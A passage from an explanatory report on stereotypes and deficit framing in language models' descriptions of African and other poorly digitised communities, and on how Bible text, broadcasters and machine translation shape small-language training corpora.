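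The portrayals also differed by race and place. Characters with Black African names mostly lived on the edges of cities or in townships, the segregated districts of the apartheid era. They worried about money, relied on their families' sacrifices and hoped to escape their circumstances. The fathers of Black male characters were often dead or missing. Characters with Afrikaans names moved easily into universities and careers.

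When Sioux McKenna tried her own name, ChatGPT put her in a flat overlooking Central Park in New York. When she was logged in, it described a researcher in Makhanda, South Africa, who drinks rooibos tea. Tshuma's character wanted to escape the "chaos" of Harare. Without information about the user, the chatbots seem to have associated an English-sounding name with America and a Black African name with hardship.

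South African incomes differ greatly by race, so some of the Black characters should be poor, but the stories include too few who aren't. The paper's main contrast is between Schalk's timetable and the hopes of Mthokozisi Sithole, who has a Zulu name and carries a notebook with a business idea in it. Different story openings may explain some of that contrast. Mthokozisi is straightening his sheets, so his story evidently comes from the opening about getting out of bed, while Schalk has just received his certificate, which naturally leads to plans.

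Counting would also have prevented small errors. McKenna and Tshuma write on the South African news site Daily Maverick that the only university the chatbots named was the University of Cape Town, but their paper quotes a Grok story in which Schalk is going to Stellenbosch. They describe the study as small and exploratory, and it is best read as a source of patterns for a larger audit to test.

The questions about development had less to do with how people look or live. Asked what developing countries need, all four chatbots listed things such as better governance, infrastructure and technology. This is deficit framing, but that is to be expected when the question is about needs. The omissions are better evidence. Asked how rich and poor countries differ, no chatbot mentioned the Guyanese historian Walter Rodney's 1972 argument that colonial extraction *produced* underdevelopment. One of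 the 16 answers mentioned the Zambian economist Dambisa Moyo's well-known criticism of aid.

### Which country has smarter people?

For *The silicon gaze* (2026), Kerche, Zook and Graham tested how a model compares places, rather than how it describes a single place in a story. Between March and May 2025, they sent GPT-4o mini 20.3 million questions, such as "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?", and instructed it to reply with only one name. The 311 comparisons ranged from bread and music to intelligence and smell. They covered 197 countries, American and Brazilian states, American and British cities, and neighbourhoods of London, New York and Rio de Janeiro.

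The researchers asked about each pair twice, reversing the names the second time, because the model sometimes just picked the first name. If the model chose the same country both times, that country gained a point and the other lost one. If the answers differed, neither score changed. Each country was paired with 196 others, so its score for each question could range from −196 to 196.

Kerche and colleagues explain the resulting rankings with five kinds of bias:

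| Bias | Proposed cause | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Availability | Some places have far more text that is easy to collect, mostly in English | France came first for bread, while sub-Saharan Africa did badly despite breads such as kisra |
| Pattern | Writers often use certain words together with certain places | Chad came last for smart people |
| Averaging | The model reduces varied sources to one dominant association | Iran came first for poetry |
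| Trope | The model repeats a familiar cliché | Costa Rica came first for "vibes", probably because of its slogan "pura vida" |
| Proxy | Something countable replaces a vague quality | The United States and Israel scored high for "entrepreneurial spirit", perhaps because start-ups are easy to count |

The researchers collected the rankings as data but interpreted their causes without examining the training corpus or comparing the rankings with statistics such as venture capital. The paper's categories of bias also overlap. It uses Persian poetry to illustrate averaging bias in one part and trope bias in another. Iran's first place for poetry may not be an error, since Persian poetry is among the world's most admired. The intelligence ranking is harder to defend, because every African country except Tunisia and South Africa was in the middle or lower.

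Similar patterns can exist within a country without showing up in national rankings. Among Brazilian states, the model rated rich São Paulo high for intelligence and rated Amazonas and Maranhão, where most people are Black, indigenous or of mixed ancestry, far lower. When choosing neighbourhoods with beautiful people, it favoured those with more white or affluent residents.

The researchers argue that forcing a choice exposes associations that the usual wording conceals, though they accept that it removes nuance. One objection is that few people use a chatbot this way. Someone who asks ChatGPT for the best country in the world gets a long answer with several criteria rather than one name. But the long answer the researchers quote also listed only high-income countries, most of them Western, which gives their argument some support.

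Forced choices show which way a model leans, but not how far. The researchers set the temperature to 0.1, which greatly exaggerates small leads. If the model gave Germany a 60 per cent chance and Brazil 40 per cent, the odds for Germany would rise from 1.5:1 to about 58:1 (1.5¹⁰, since 1 ÷ 0.1 is 10), so the model would answer "Germany" about 98 per cent of the time. A slight preference would look the same in the rankings as an overwhelming one. For the same reason, it isn't very impressive that the model repeated its answer 97 per cent of the time. The answers also didn't always form a consistent order, since the model could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

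About 16 per cent of the comparisons between countries ended in a tie or a refusal. This figure includes pairs where the model answered both times but contradicted itself, so it overstates how often the model refused to answer. Ties and refusals were most common for insulting questions, such as which people are uglier or lazier, probably because of safety tuning. Rankings for those questions are therefore based on fewer pairs and are less reliable than rankings for safety or political stability.

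### Places that never come up

A forced comparison can rank a country last only if the researchers include it. In ordinary use, a model may never mention that country. *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025), by Rida Qadri and colleagues, distinguishes two forms of cultural erasure. A model can simplify a culture by describing it through a narrow set of themes, or it can omit the culture altogether.

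To study simplification, the researchers had a language model describe cities around the world and measured how much of each description was about culture and how much was about the economy. This can show that a model writes mainly about one city's temples and another's banks, but not which description is wrong, because some cities are known mainly for their banks.

To study omission, Qadri and colleagues asked for travel recommendations for people interested in culture and counted how often each country appeared. Certain regions were largely missing. The researchers see a "western gaze" in the results and warn that an application may present the tastes of one travel market as if everyone shared them. They tested only one language model and one commercial interface.

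*On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026), a paper on how researchers define and measure erasure, describes countries that appear in fewer than 10 per cent of a model's recommendations as minimally represented. That threshold can mislead, because if every answer named ten countries and the model chose evenly among 195, each country would appear in only about 5 per cent of answers and all of them would count as minimally represented. Differences in how often countries appear are better evidence of erasure. A traveller who gets Italy in every answer and Malawi in none has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

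## Does safety tuning remove stereotypes or make them flattering?

Stories by language models about poorly digitised communities contain few open insults, and safety tuning is a likely reason. But a model can switch from calling a village backward to calling it vibrant without describing it any better.

### How praise gets past the raters

Suppose a developer's raters compare three descriptions of people in a Malawian district. The first calls them poor and backward. The second says they have a vibrant culture, a rich heritage and a resilient spirit. The third says that many of them grow tobacco, that the bus to Lilongwe takes four hours and that the secondary school needs a chemistry teacher. If the raters are told to penalise insults, they will reject the first description but have no reason to reject the second, even though it would fit a town in Peru or Nepal just as well.

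Published rating criteria give this explanation some support. *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) found that the criterion closest to stereotyping in a rubric released by OpenAI was "Denigrates a protected class". The word "vibrant" doesn't denigrate anyone, so it wouldn't meet that criterion. *From Language to Country to Valence* (Sun, 2026) reports that major benchmarks focus mainly on negative stereotypes, so standard tests may miss the problem too.

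Penalising insults would not by itself make stock praise dominate a model's output. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 per cent of an untuned model's descriptions are insulting, 30 per cent are stock praise and 50 per cent are specific. If tuning removes only the insults, stock praise rises to 30 / 80, or 37.5 per cent, and specific descriptions rise to 62.5 per cent. For stock praise to dominate, raters must also prefer it to plain detail. If tuning also made stock praise three times as likely relative to specific descriptions, its share would be 90 / 140, or 64 per cent. Raters might well prefer it, since praise sounds friendly and a rater who lives far away can't easily check details such as local bus times.

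Tuning seems to favour agreeable answers in general. In *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5 models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. At four of the five sizes tested, the tuned model gave kinder, more socially approved answers to survey questions. When the researchers told three tuned models to answer as selfish, antisocial people, the models still couldn't give answers less kind than the human average on three of six traits, including tolerance of harm. The same tendency might contribute to the kind neighbours and happy endings in the uniform story plot that Rettberg and Wigers found, but this evidence is indirect because survey answers aren't descriptions of communities.

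### Words that mark a group

Cheng and colleagues argued early on that models' praise could itself be stereotypical. They collected 2,700 self-descriptions from GPT-3.5 in December 2022 and GPT-4 in May 2023, using prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." The prompts covered five ethnic groups and three genders. The paper's title, "Marked Personas", refers to the linguistic idea that people "mark" what they consider unusual. American writers, for example, often mention a person's race only if the person isn't white.

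To find the words that mark a group, the researchers compared descriptions of that group with descriptions of white people. If "vibrant" appears 30 times in 10,000 words about Latin Americans and 5 times in 10,000 words about white people, the odds of the word are about six times as high for Latin Americans. The natural logarithm of 6 is 1.79. The standard error, a measure of the uncertainty in that figure, is roughly √(1/30 + 1/5), or 0.48. Dividing 1.79 by 0.48 gives a z-score of 3.7, above the cut-off of 1.96. A word with counts of 3 and 1 would score about 1 and wouldn't qualify. The real method also adjusts for how common each word is overall. For a combined group such as Latina women, a word had to pass two tests, one against white people and one against men.

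The table shows some of the words that passed for GPT-4.

| Group | Distinguishing words |
| --- | --- |
| White | blue, fair, blonde, freckles |
| Black | strength, powerful, community, resilience |
| Asian | heritage, silky, golden, delicate |
| Middle Eastern | traditional, religious, cultural, headscarf |
| Latin American | vibrant, heritage, passionate, proud |

All the elements of the stock description appear here, but they are split between groups. The models mentioned eye colours and freckles when describing white people, and culture when describing the others. The researchers also had the models write stories. Neutral words such as "town" and "shop" distinguished stories about the default groups, while stories about the others featured "dreams" and "worked hard".

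A comparison with human writing suggests that something had removed negative stereotypes from the models' descriptions. In an earlier study, Black and white Americans had answered the same prompts about being Black or white. Cheng and colleagues checked the human and model descriptions against a list of stereotypes about Black people. The models used words from the list more often than the human writers did, but only words that weren't negative, such as "tall" and "athletic". They never used "lazy", "violent" or "uneducated".

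One weakness of the word list is that it includes words, such as "tall", that can describe anyone. GPT-3.5 used more of the "Black" words for white people than for Black people. The prompts also name an ethnic group, which encourages the model to write about ethnicity. The groups themselves are American categories, so a Quechua farmer and a lawyer in Buenos Aires would both count as Latin American.

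Cheng and colleagues couldn't tell whether the praise came from tuning, the training data or something else. OpenAI hadn't disclosed its methods, and people's own ethnic stereotypes had become more common and less negative over time, so the models may simply have copied modern writing. In GPT-3.5's descriptions, "independent" distinguished only women and "leader" distinguished only Black people, which is some evidence of deliberate correction. Singling out women as independent implies that their independence is worth remarking on.

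### Which associations do models refuse to make?

Newer models still treat insults and praise differently. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues at the company Enkrypt AI (*Redirected, Not Removed*, April 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi-K2. In one task, the models had to choose a caste from a list to fill the blank in sentences such as "The ___ person was considered pure and sacred". The researchers counted how often the models refused negative descriptions and how often they refused positive ones.

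| Subject | Refused, negative description | Refused, positive description |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Race | 13.6% | 3.4% |
| Religion | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| Caste | 8.7% | 1.0% |
| Rich and poor countries | 5.7% | 0.2% |
| Accent or variety of English | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Social class | 1.3% | 0.5% |

When the models did answer, they almost always chose the group that matched the stereotype, for both kinds of description. They paired Brahmins with purity and Chamars, a Dalit caste, with pollution.

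Kumar and colleagues conclude that safety tuning blocks negative stereotypes and lets positive ones through, but "blocks" is too strong. Even for race, the models refused fewer than one negative prompt in seven. For class, there was hardly any protection against negative stereotypes, so there was little asymmetry. That matters for deficit framing, which is so often about poverty.

The positive prompts also don't test whether models use the stock description, such as calling Chamars vibrant or Kenyans resilient. A stereotyped answer to these prompts was one that praised a privileged group, for example by calling Brahmins pure. The study therefore shows that models seldom object to praise that supports a social hierarchy.

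The format of a question clearly matters a lot, but not always in the direction the paper proposes. Its broader claim is that models resist stereotypes when a question is obviously a test and reproduce them when it isn't. When asked outright which group should get a job or a resource, models refused 16.1 per cent of the time, but 98 per cent of their answers were stereotypical. The share was lower, at 81.5 per cent, when they were asked to complete a sentence, which is a less obvious test. Claude Haiku 4.5 did resist stereotypes on another obvious test, choosing the stereotypical answer only 16 per cent of the time.

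Work on the AfriStereo dataset provides more direct evidence about African communities. To enlarge the dataset, Le Beux and colleagues asked several models to write negative stereotypes about groups in Nigeria, Kenya and Senegal. Claude 4 and Gemini Flash 2.5 frequently refused. GPT-5 was cautious but wrote about 400 entries before it needed another prompt, and DeepSeek-V3 readily wrote 300 at a time. The researchers don't give refusal rates, and few harmful requests are easier to recognise than one for "negative stereotypes". Still, the refusals show that some developers' protections extend to these communities.

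### Deficit stories from tuned models

Tuned models still describe communities by what they lack, so tuning does not turn all stereotypes into praise. In *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* (Saeed, Abdul-Mageed and Shehata, 2025), four tuned models wrote 100,800 debates, in seven languages, between a "modern" expert and a "stereotyped" one. For each role, the model had to choose from Westerners, Arabs, South Asians, Indians and Africans. The topics were women's rights, terrorism, religion and "backwardness".

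The models almost never gave Westerners the stereotyped role. In the debates about backwardness, they often gave it to Africans and wrote arguments for them about failing institutions and poor technology. Saeed and colleagues describe these arguments as "narratives of cultural deficit" without slurs. The table shows how often each model gave Africans the stereotyped role on this topic. An even split among the five groups would give each 20 per cent.

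| Model | English | Swahili | Nigerian Pidgin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 58.4% | 42.3% | 77.3% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 40.4% | 55.7% | 72.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 30.3% | 25.3% | 47.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8.5% | 20.2% | 7.0% |

The study concludes that bias grows in languages with little digital text. On this topic, three of the four models showed that pattern in Nigerian Pidgin, but in Swahili two models chose Africans less often than in English. Claude's low figures for Africans aren't reassuring, since it mostly gave the role to Arabs instead.

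The main weakness is that the prompt requires a "stereotyped" group and specifies what that group's expert must argue. A model could choose Africans simply because they are often stereotyped as backward. Saeed and colleagues reply that the choices changed with the language and that the arguments went into specific detail. This only partly answers the objection, and they agree that a test with neutral labels such as "Expert A" would be better, but they didn't run one.

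Other studies found deficit framing even when the prompts didn't ask for it. When McKenna and Tshuma gave chatbots little more than a name and an opening line, characters with Black African names still worried about money in townships. *StereoTales* (2026) found harmful associations in stories from every provider it tested, including the newest proprietary models, and larger and more capable models were no better. Safety tuning seems to remove insulting words more reliably than unflattering plots.

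### The same model before and after tuning

Comparing a model with its own untuned version is the best way to separate the effects of tuning from those of training data. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, its successor trained with human feedback. The study measured which adjectives each model associated with African Americans when the prompt named the group. It also measured which adjectives each model associated with the writers of tweets in African American English and of matching versions in standard American English.

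When the prompt named the group, GPT-3's top five adjectives were "aggressive", "loud", "radical", "musical" and "lazy". GPT-3.5's were "brilliant", "passionate", "musical", "imaginative" and "artistic". The average favourability of the top adjectives, on a scale from −2 to 2, rose from −0.22 to 1.05. With the tweets, where dialect was the only clue to the writer's race, the average rose only from −1.15 to −1.03. GPT-3.5's adjectives for these writers included "lazy", "dirty" and "suspicious".

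"Musical" is on both lists, and it was also among the top stereotypes that Americans reported in a 1933 survey. Tuning replaced the insults and kept this compliment. But "brilliant" wasn't among the top stereotypes in any of the human surveys, so GPT-3.5 did more than keep favourable stereotypes from the older surveys. OpenAI may also have changed other things between the two models, which would make the effect of human feedback less certain.

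Models also show hidden associations of this kind with Nigerian varieties of English. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) tested ten open models on the same 260 statements in four varieties of English, and measured which adjectives the models predicted for the speaker as a tenant, neighbour or roommate. Nigerian Pidgin drew the most negative adjectives overall. Nigerian Standard English drew more favourable adjectives than standard American English for tenants, but did worse as the relationship became closer. A language model wrote the Nigerian versions and two native speakers of Nigerian English checked them, so the Pidgin may not be quite what Nigerians would write. The study mainly compares varieties of English rather than tuned and untuned models.

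Tuning made a bigger difference to job suggestions. In *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses*, Forcada Rodríguez, Perez-de-Viñaspre and colleagues (2025) asked models to suggest work for a friend who had lost a job and might have to return to one of 25 countries, including Colombia, Morocco and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Untuned models disproportionately suggested low-prestige work for people from some of these countries. Llama 3 8B Instruct, the tuned version of Llama 3 8B, spread its suggestions much more evenly.

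Some of that improvement may come from the difference in sample size. In English, the untuned Llama 3 produced only 7,837 job suggestions, compared with 281,124 from the tuned version. Spread over 25 countries and 22 types of work, that is about 14 suggestions per combination against 511, and small counts look more uneven by chance. However, chance alone wouldn't explain why the low-prestige jobs went to Colombians and Congolese. This result is good evidence that tuning can reduce a bias without replacing it with flattering stereotypes.

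Another comparison suggests that tuning often leaves a model's ranking of countries largely unchanged. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024) examined a *reward model*, software that learns raters' preferences and then scores answers during tuning. The researchers had it score 181 countries as answers to 554 Reddit questions, such as which country has the best flag. Its ranking closely matched Americans' opinions of countries in a 2017 Gallup poll (correlation 0.93), and it gave low scores to countries in central Africa. Yet Starling, the language model tuned with it, still ranked countries much as related untuned models did. The researchers' explanation is that such questions rarely came up during tuning. If descriptions of Malawian villages are also rare in tuning, the clichés in a model's descriptions of them probably come from the training corpus.

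None of these comparisons covers how a model *describes* a poorly digitised community before and after safety tuning. Testing this would be fairly easy, because some developers release both versions of their open models. Researchers could have each version describe the same Malawian town 100 times and count the insults, the stock praise and the details that a resident could confirm. Untuned models follow instructions badly, so it would be better to give both versions an opening sentence to continue.

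### Black Vikings and Black slave traders

Attempts to correct stereotypes can also produce new errors. In February 2024, Google's Gemini drew racially diverse Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings. Conservative critics accused it of an anti-white agenda, and Google suspended the tool, according to Africa Is Country's *When a black viking meets a black slave trader*. The push for diversity that made these images historically inaccurate could have improved a picture of "a doctor".

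Alenichev, Kingori and Peeters Grietens, who wrote the article, had already seen similar pictures from Midjourney. Of 100 images of a "British slave trader", 96 showed Black people, as did 81 of 100 images of a "British slave owner". Midjourney also drew King Leopold II of Belgium, whose rule killed huge numbers of Congolese people, as a Black man.

Midjourney probably produced these pictures because it associated the word "slave" with Black people and applied the association to everyone in the scene. Over-correction is a less likely cause, because a rule that added diversity to every picture should have produced far more white patients in the same team's medical scenes, where Midjourney hardly ever drew them. An absurdly diverse picture therefore doesn't prove that safety measures went too far.

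Midjourney did have safety measures of another kind. It rejected prompts that lightly hinted at nudity, with a message about respectful representation, but it drew slave traders wearing chains as jewellery. A nudity filter misses such images, just as raters who look for insults miss other problems.

Gemini's mistakes were mainly about who appears in pictures of Europe. Adding more Papua New Guineans to pictures of offices wouldn't help much if the generator still drew them in face paint.

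### Can praise do harm?

In 1996, the psychologists Peter Glick and Susan Fiske described a benevolent form of sexism, such as the belief that women are naturally nurturing, which people often fail to recognise as prejudice. Fiske and colleagues proposed in 2002 that people tend to see low-status groups as warm but incompetent and high-status groups as competent but cold. "Hospitable" and "community-minded" fit the stereotype of low-status groups. An auditor could check whether a model praises Malawians only for warmth and Germans only for skill. Models don't always follow this pattern, however, since GPT-3.5 used "leader" for Black people.

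Cheng and colleagues cite research by Czopp and others (2015) on the practical harms of flattering stereotypes, including unwelcome "compliments" at work and equal-opportunity programmes that overlook certain ethnic groups. They also cite studies that link the ideal of the "Strong Black Woman" to psychological distress, poor health and suicidal behaviour. If everyone expects a woman to be resilient, she may get less help, and her hardships may start to look normal.

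This research gives good reason for concern, but it doesn't measure how a chatbot's adjectives affect readers. A link between an ideal and distress doesn't show which causes the other, since women under more strain may have more need to see themselves as strong. The ideal also comes from family, colleagues and the wider culture, and it concerns Black women in the United States. A Malawian teacher who reads that her people are resilient may feel patronised, pleased or indifferent.

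The change from insults to praise is arguably a real improvement. A child who asks a chatbot about her own ethnic group is better off reading that it is proud of its music than that it is lazy. Refusals like those Le Beux and colleagues met also make it harder to generate ethnic insults in bulk. Tuning seems to have changed which jobs the model recommended as well as how polite it was.

Removing the praise could also cause problems. Cheng and colleagues recommend further study of "critical refusal", in which a model declines to write a persona for a demographic group because it can't do so without stereotypes. But a Malawian novelist would then be refused the kind of character draft that someone writing about an unmarked American would get. Raters could instead reward details that residents can confirm, such as the price of a bus ticket, but developers would have to hire some raters who know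 the place.

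## What happens when local-language text is translated from English by machine?

Much of the text in small languages began in English or another large language, and was then translated by software, missionaries or a foreign news service, so someone elsewhere chose what it says. A developer who trains a model on more Chichewa to reduce clichés about Malawi may therefore be adding text that mostly doesn't come from Malawians.

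### Bibles and broadcasters

Much of the corpus text in the smallest languages is scripture. For *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) checked which websites supplied their corpus, which covers 1,868 pairs of a language and a script. In 1,320 of these pairs (about 70 per cent), more than half of the documents came from Bible or Wikipedia sites, mostly Bible sites. Two of the sites specialise in scripture for Papua New Guinea, and others serve Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander languages.

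The 70 per cent is a share of languages, not of text, and 642 of the combinations have 100 documents or fewer. The count could be too high or too low. The software that identified each page's language had often learned that language from the Bible alone, so it may have missed everyday writing that looks different. But the researchers labelled only the most common sites by hand, so they probably missed some smaller religious ones.

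Bibles suit translation research because their numbered verses line up across languages, according to *Targum* (2026), which presents a collection of New Testament translations. For Tangkhul, a language of Northeast India, the training data in *Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Tangkhul–English* (2026) are mainly Bible verses, with stories and conversations starting only at row 31,095. Another collection, JW300, contains text from Jehovah's Witnesses publications in over 300 languages.

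Religious texts differ from everyday speech in vocabulary, grammar and subject. The Bible mentions shepherds, vineyards and Roman governors but not buses or chemistry teachers, and a model can't learn from it how people in Port Moresby buy groceries. Most Papua New Guineans are Christians, though, and local speakers often help to translate the Bible, so it isn't simply foreign to its readers.

Newly commissioned text is often translated from English too. The data for *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a translation system for 1,600 languages, include sentences and short documents that people translated from English into more than 100 languages. They also include 4,000 English words and phrases with translations into 173 languages. The translators may well be members of the communities, but the English originals determined the topics.

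Foreign broadcasters are a third source. The BBC and Germany's Deutsche Welle, for example, publish news in Hausa, Swahili and Amharic. Penedo and colleagues didn't count broadcasters, so the broadcasters' share of these corpora is unknown. Many of their reporters are native speakers, so the language should be good, but editors abroad may still influence which stories are covered and how. Kenyan journalists at the BBC argued with editors in London about how to describe the violence of 2007.

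### How repeated sentences reveal machine translation

Machine translation is harder to count, because translated pages are rarely labelled. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024) looked for sentences that exist in many languages. It started from a public collection of sentence pairs that software had matched across Common Crawl pages. If "hello" matches "hola" in one pair and "olá" in another, all three belong in one group. Merging the pairs this way produced 2.19 billion groups, containing 6.38 billion sentences in 90 languages.

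The researchers then compared sentences by how many languages their group contained.

| Languages in the group | Share of all sentences in groups | Estimated translation quality | English sentences classed as conversation or opinion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 42.9% | 74.5 | 22.5% |
| 3–4 | 29.7% | 72.7 | 29.9% |
| 5–7 | 15.7% | 70.4 | 33.3% |
| 8 or more | 11.7% | 68.3 | 40.1% |

Of the sentences that had a translation, 57.1 per cent existed in at least three languages (the sum of the last three rows). This is not a share of all sentences on the web.

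The falling quality is the main evidence that software produced the larger groups. A company that pays a translator usually wants only one or two languages, while a free tool can translate into forty as easily as one. However, software also generated the quality scores, and they cover only translations among English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese, none of which is a low-resource language.

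Small languages mostly appear in the large groups, where the same text exists in many languages. Suppose nine articles exist only in English and German, and a tenth exists in English, German, Hausa and 38 other languages. The average German article exists in 5.9 languages ((9 × 2 + 41) / 10), but the only Hausa article exists in 41. In the real data, sentences in the ten smallest languages existed in 8.6 languages on average, compared with 4.0 for sentences in the ten largest.

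A large group doesn't prove machine translation, because Bible verses exist in hundreds of languages and people translated many of them. But religion accounted for only 5.4 per cent of the English sentences in groups of eight or more. The team behind ParaCrawl, another collection of sentence pairs, told Thompson and colleagues that when it removed pages made with common translation plug-ins, it lost most of its pairs in small languages that popular translation tools support.

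Thompson and colleagues conclude that machine translation makes up a large fraction of the whole web in small languages. This is plausible, but they lacked the totals needed to calculate what percentage of sentences had a translation somewhere for the 36 smallest of their 90 languages. The figure was 9.4 per cent for English and 17.5 per cent for French. The software that matched the sentences also tended to select machine translations over human ones, so the collection may contain too many of them.

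The content of translated text matters more for portrayals than its quantity. The researchers looked up 100 of the conversation and opinion sentences that appeared in many languages. Most came from low-effort articles on subjects such as being taken more seriously at work or six tips for new boat owners. The articles seemed to have been written in English, and the likely motive for both writing and translating them was advertising income.

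Such pages don't describe Hausa farmers at all, whether as poor or as vibrant. Sentences about travel made up only 1.9 per cent of the English sentences in the largest groups, a smaller share than in the two-language groups. Bulk translation of this kind therefore seems more likely to produce text that leaves out the community whose language it uses than text that portrays that community as exotic.

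The underlying web pages date from December 2017 to February 2020, before chatbots could also write such articles. Languages that no popular translation tool supported were then largely protected from machine-translated text, but a system for 1,600 languages removes much of that protection.

### A hundred lines from each corpus

Some corpora labelled as a small language contain hardly any text in that language. For *Quality at a Glance* (2021), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues recruited 51 volunteers to check 205 corpora from five public collections, usually by reading 100 lines of each. Fifteen corpora had no correct sentences, and fewer than half of the lines were usable in 87 of the 205. African languages were among the worst affected. In one collection, much of the "Shona" was Kinyarwanda and much of the "Hawaiian" was Twi, a language of Ghana. The JW300 data for Zambian sign language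 was in English.

Developers can easily overlook this, because a random sample from a multilingual collection comes mostly from large languages. In mC4, a collection that Google used to train a language model, the average corpus was 72 per cent correct when every language counted equally and 93 per cent correct when languages were weighted by corpus size.

The volunteers also found sentence pairs that looked like translations but stated different facts. In one pair, the English sentence named Boris Johnson as prime minister of the UK, and the Dutch sentence named Mark Rutte as prime minister of the Netherlands. A translation model trained on such pairs may produce grammatical sentences that replace a fact about one place with a fact about another.

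This audit can't show how much of the text was machine-translated, because Kreutzer and colleagues didn't try to estimate it and had no label for sentences that are correct but unnatural. Some volunteers relied on dictionaries and web searches because nobody available spoke the language. A stiff translation in the right language would therefore have passed as correct, so the audit probably overstates the quality of the corpora. But the researchers deliberately included the smallest corpora in each collection, so the figures don't describe a typical language.

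### Wikipedia editions with few speakers

Wikipedia is usually the other large source of text in a small language. It has 341 active editions, 53 of them in African languages, according to the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026). Together, those 53 hold less than 5 per cent of all articles, while the German edition alone holds 4.6 per cent.

A Wikipedia edition in a language with few speakers is easy to fill with machine translation. Volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that 40 to 60 per cent of articles were uncorrected machine translations, the journalist Jacob Judah reported in *MIT Technology Review* in September 2025. These figures are impressions, and volunteers who spend their time correcting bad articles may overestimate how many there are. The magazine also audited the edition in Inuktitut, an Inuit language of Canada, and found machine-translated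 passages in more than two thirds of the pages longer than a few sentences. People who post machine translations often mean well. According to Global Voices' *Lost in translation* (2026), some want to help a language catch up online but can't judge whether the translation is right.

On 12 September 2025 a member of Wikimedia's Language Committee announced that the Greenlandic Wikipedia would close, partly because of machine translation. According to the statement, reposted as *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, the language has about 60,000 speakers, but the edition had only one or two Greenlandic contributors in two decades. Early Greenlandic translation software, and later tools such as Google Translate, had filled articles with nonsense, which the edition's only active administrator, who had studied Greenlandic, had to find and delete. The committee also worried that readers would mistake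 the nonsense for real Greenlandic.

People can do this kind of damage without machine translation. In August 2020 a Reddit user discovered that an American teenager who didn't speak Scots had written a huge number of articles for Scots Wikipedia. *How a Scots Wikipedia scandal highlighted AI's data problem* (Rivero, 2020) describes them as English with a put-on Scottish accent and attributes most of the edition to the teenager, though other counts suggest about a third, or nearly 23,000 articles. Within days, 74 people had joined a group to rewrite the articles. Greenlandic had no such group, so the number of interested speakers online seems to matter more than the first mistake.

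Some Wikipedia editions are large because bots wrote many of their articles. The edition in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, is one of the largest, and a single bot wrote almost all of it.

*How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2026) measured this more systematically by applying filters for messy web text to every Wikipedia edition except English. One filter removed characters from the wrong script, and others removed identical and nearly identical articles. Together the filters removed 29 per cent of the articles but only 12 per cent of the characters, because the removed articles were mostly short.

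Cebuano lost 80 per cent of its articles. Yoruba, a major Nigerian language, lost almost 60 per cent from identical articles alone, many of which contained only the word for "reference". In Dagbani, a language of northern Ghana, 48 pages about different places had the same text, which gave little more than the place's municipality. This repetition flattened the differences between the places, although it was not a stereotype.

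Even among the languages with the least digital text, 113 had editions in the best of the study's four quality groups, which Tatariya and colleagues take as a sign of dedicated moderators. But the study's filters detect repetition and foreign scripts, not translation, so an edition made entirely of fluent machine translations, each on a different subject, could also reach the top group.

### Does bad translation train worse translators?

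Machine-translated pages can end up in the training data of later translation systems. David Yarowsky, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, told Rivero that this reinforces existing failings "like an echo chamber". The evidence is much stronger for some steps in this cycle than for others.

| Link | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Software translates badly into a small language | Measured directly for many languages |
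| People publish the translations | Measured indirectly for 90 languages, estimated by volunteers for some Wikipedia editions |
| Crawlers put them into corpora | Measured, since Thompson and colleagues found them in Common Crawl |
| They make the next model worse | Partly measured, through correlations and filtering tests |
| The next model's errors go online and the cycle repeats | Not measured |

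For the fourth link, Kreutzer and colleagues compared their quality ratings with the performance of a translation model trained on two of the audited collections and similar data. Across 21 languages, those with better data tended to have better translation into English (rank correlation 0.44). But the ratings cover every kind of bad data, including text in the wrong language.

Tatariya and colleagues trained models on raw and filtered Wikipedias. The models trained on filtered text did about as well or better, and the gains were largest for low-quality editions. This shows that junk can hurt a model, but the junk was mostly repeated templates. Neither study isolates the effect of machine translation.

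Even if every link holds, the errors need not grow forever. Suppose a translator trained only on human text makes mistakes in 10 per cent of its sentences because there is so little text. Each later translator makes those mistakes too, and also copies the previous translator's mistakes in proportion to the machine-made share of the corpus. If half of the corpus is machine-made, the second translator makes mistakes in 15 per cent of sentences (10 + 0.5 × 10) and the third in 17.5 per cent, and the rate levels off at 20 per cent. If four fifths is machine-made, it levels off at 50 per cent.

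Better methods can offset the errors that the loop adds. If they cut the first figure from 10 to 5 per cent, a corpus that is half machine-made leads to a final error rate of 10 per cent, the same as the old methods would give without the loop. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is consistent with what has happened so far. Thompson and colleagues observe that machine translation has improved dramatically over a decade in which its output was also filling the web. They add that much of the translated text online comes from older, weaker systems, so a new model may learn mistakes that current systems no longer make.

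Languages are most at risk when machines produce almost all the text and nobody corrects it, as in the Greenlandic edition of Wikipedia. Closing that edition removes one source of errors, but the errors remain in corpora that developers have already downloaded.

### Good grammar, borrowed descriptions

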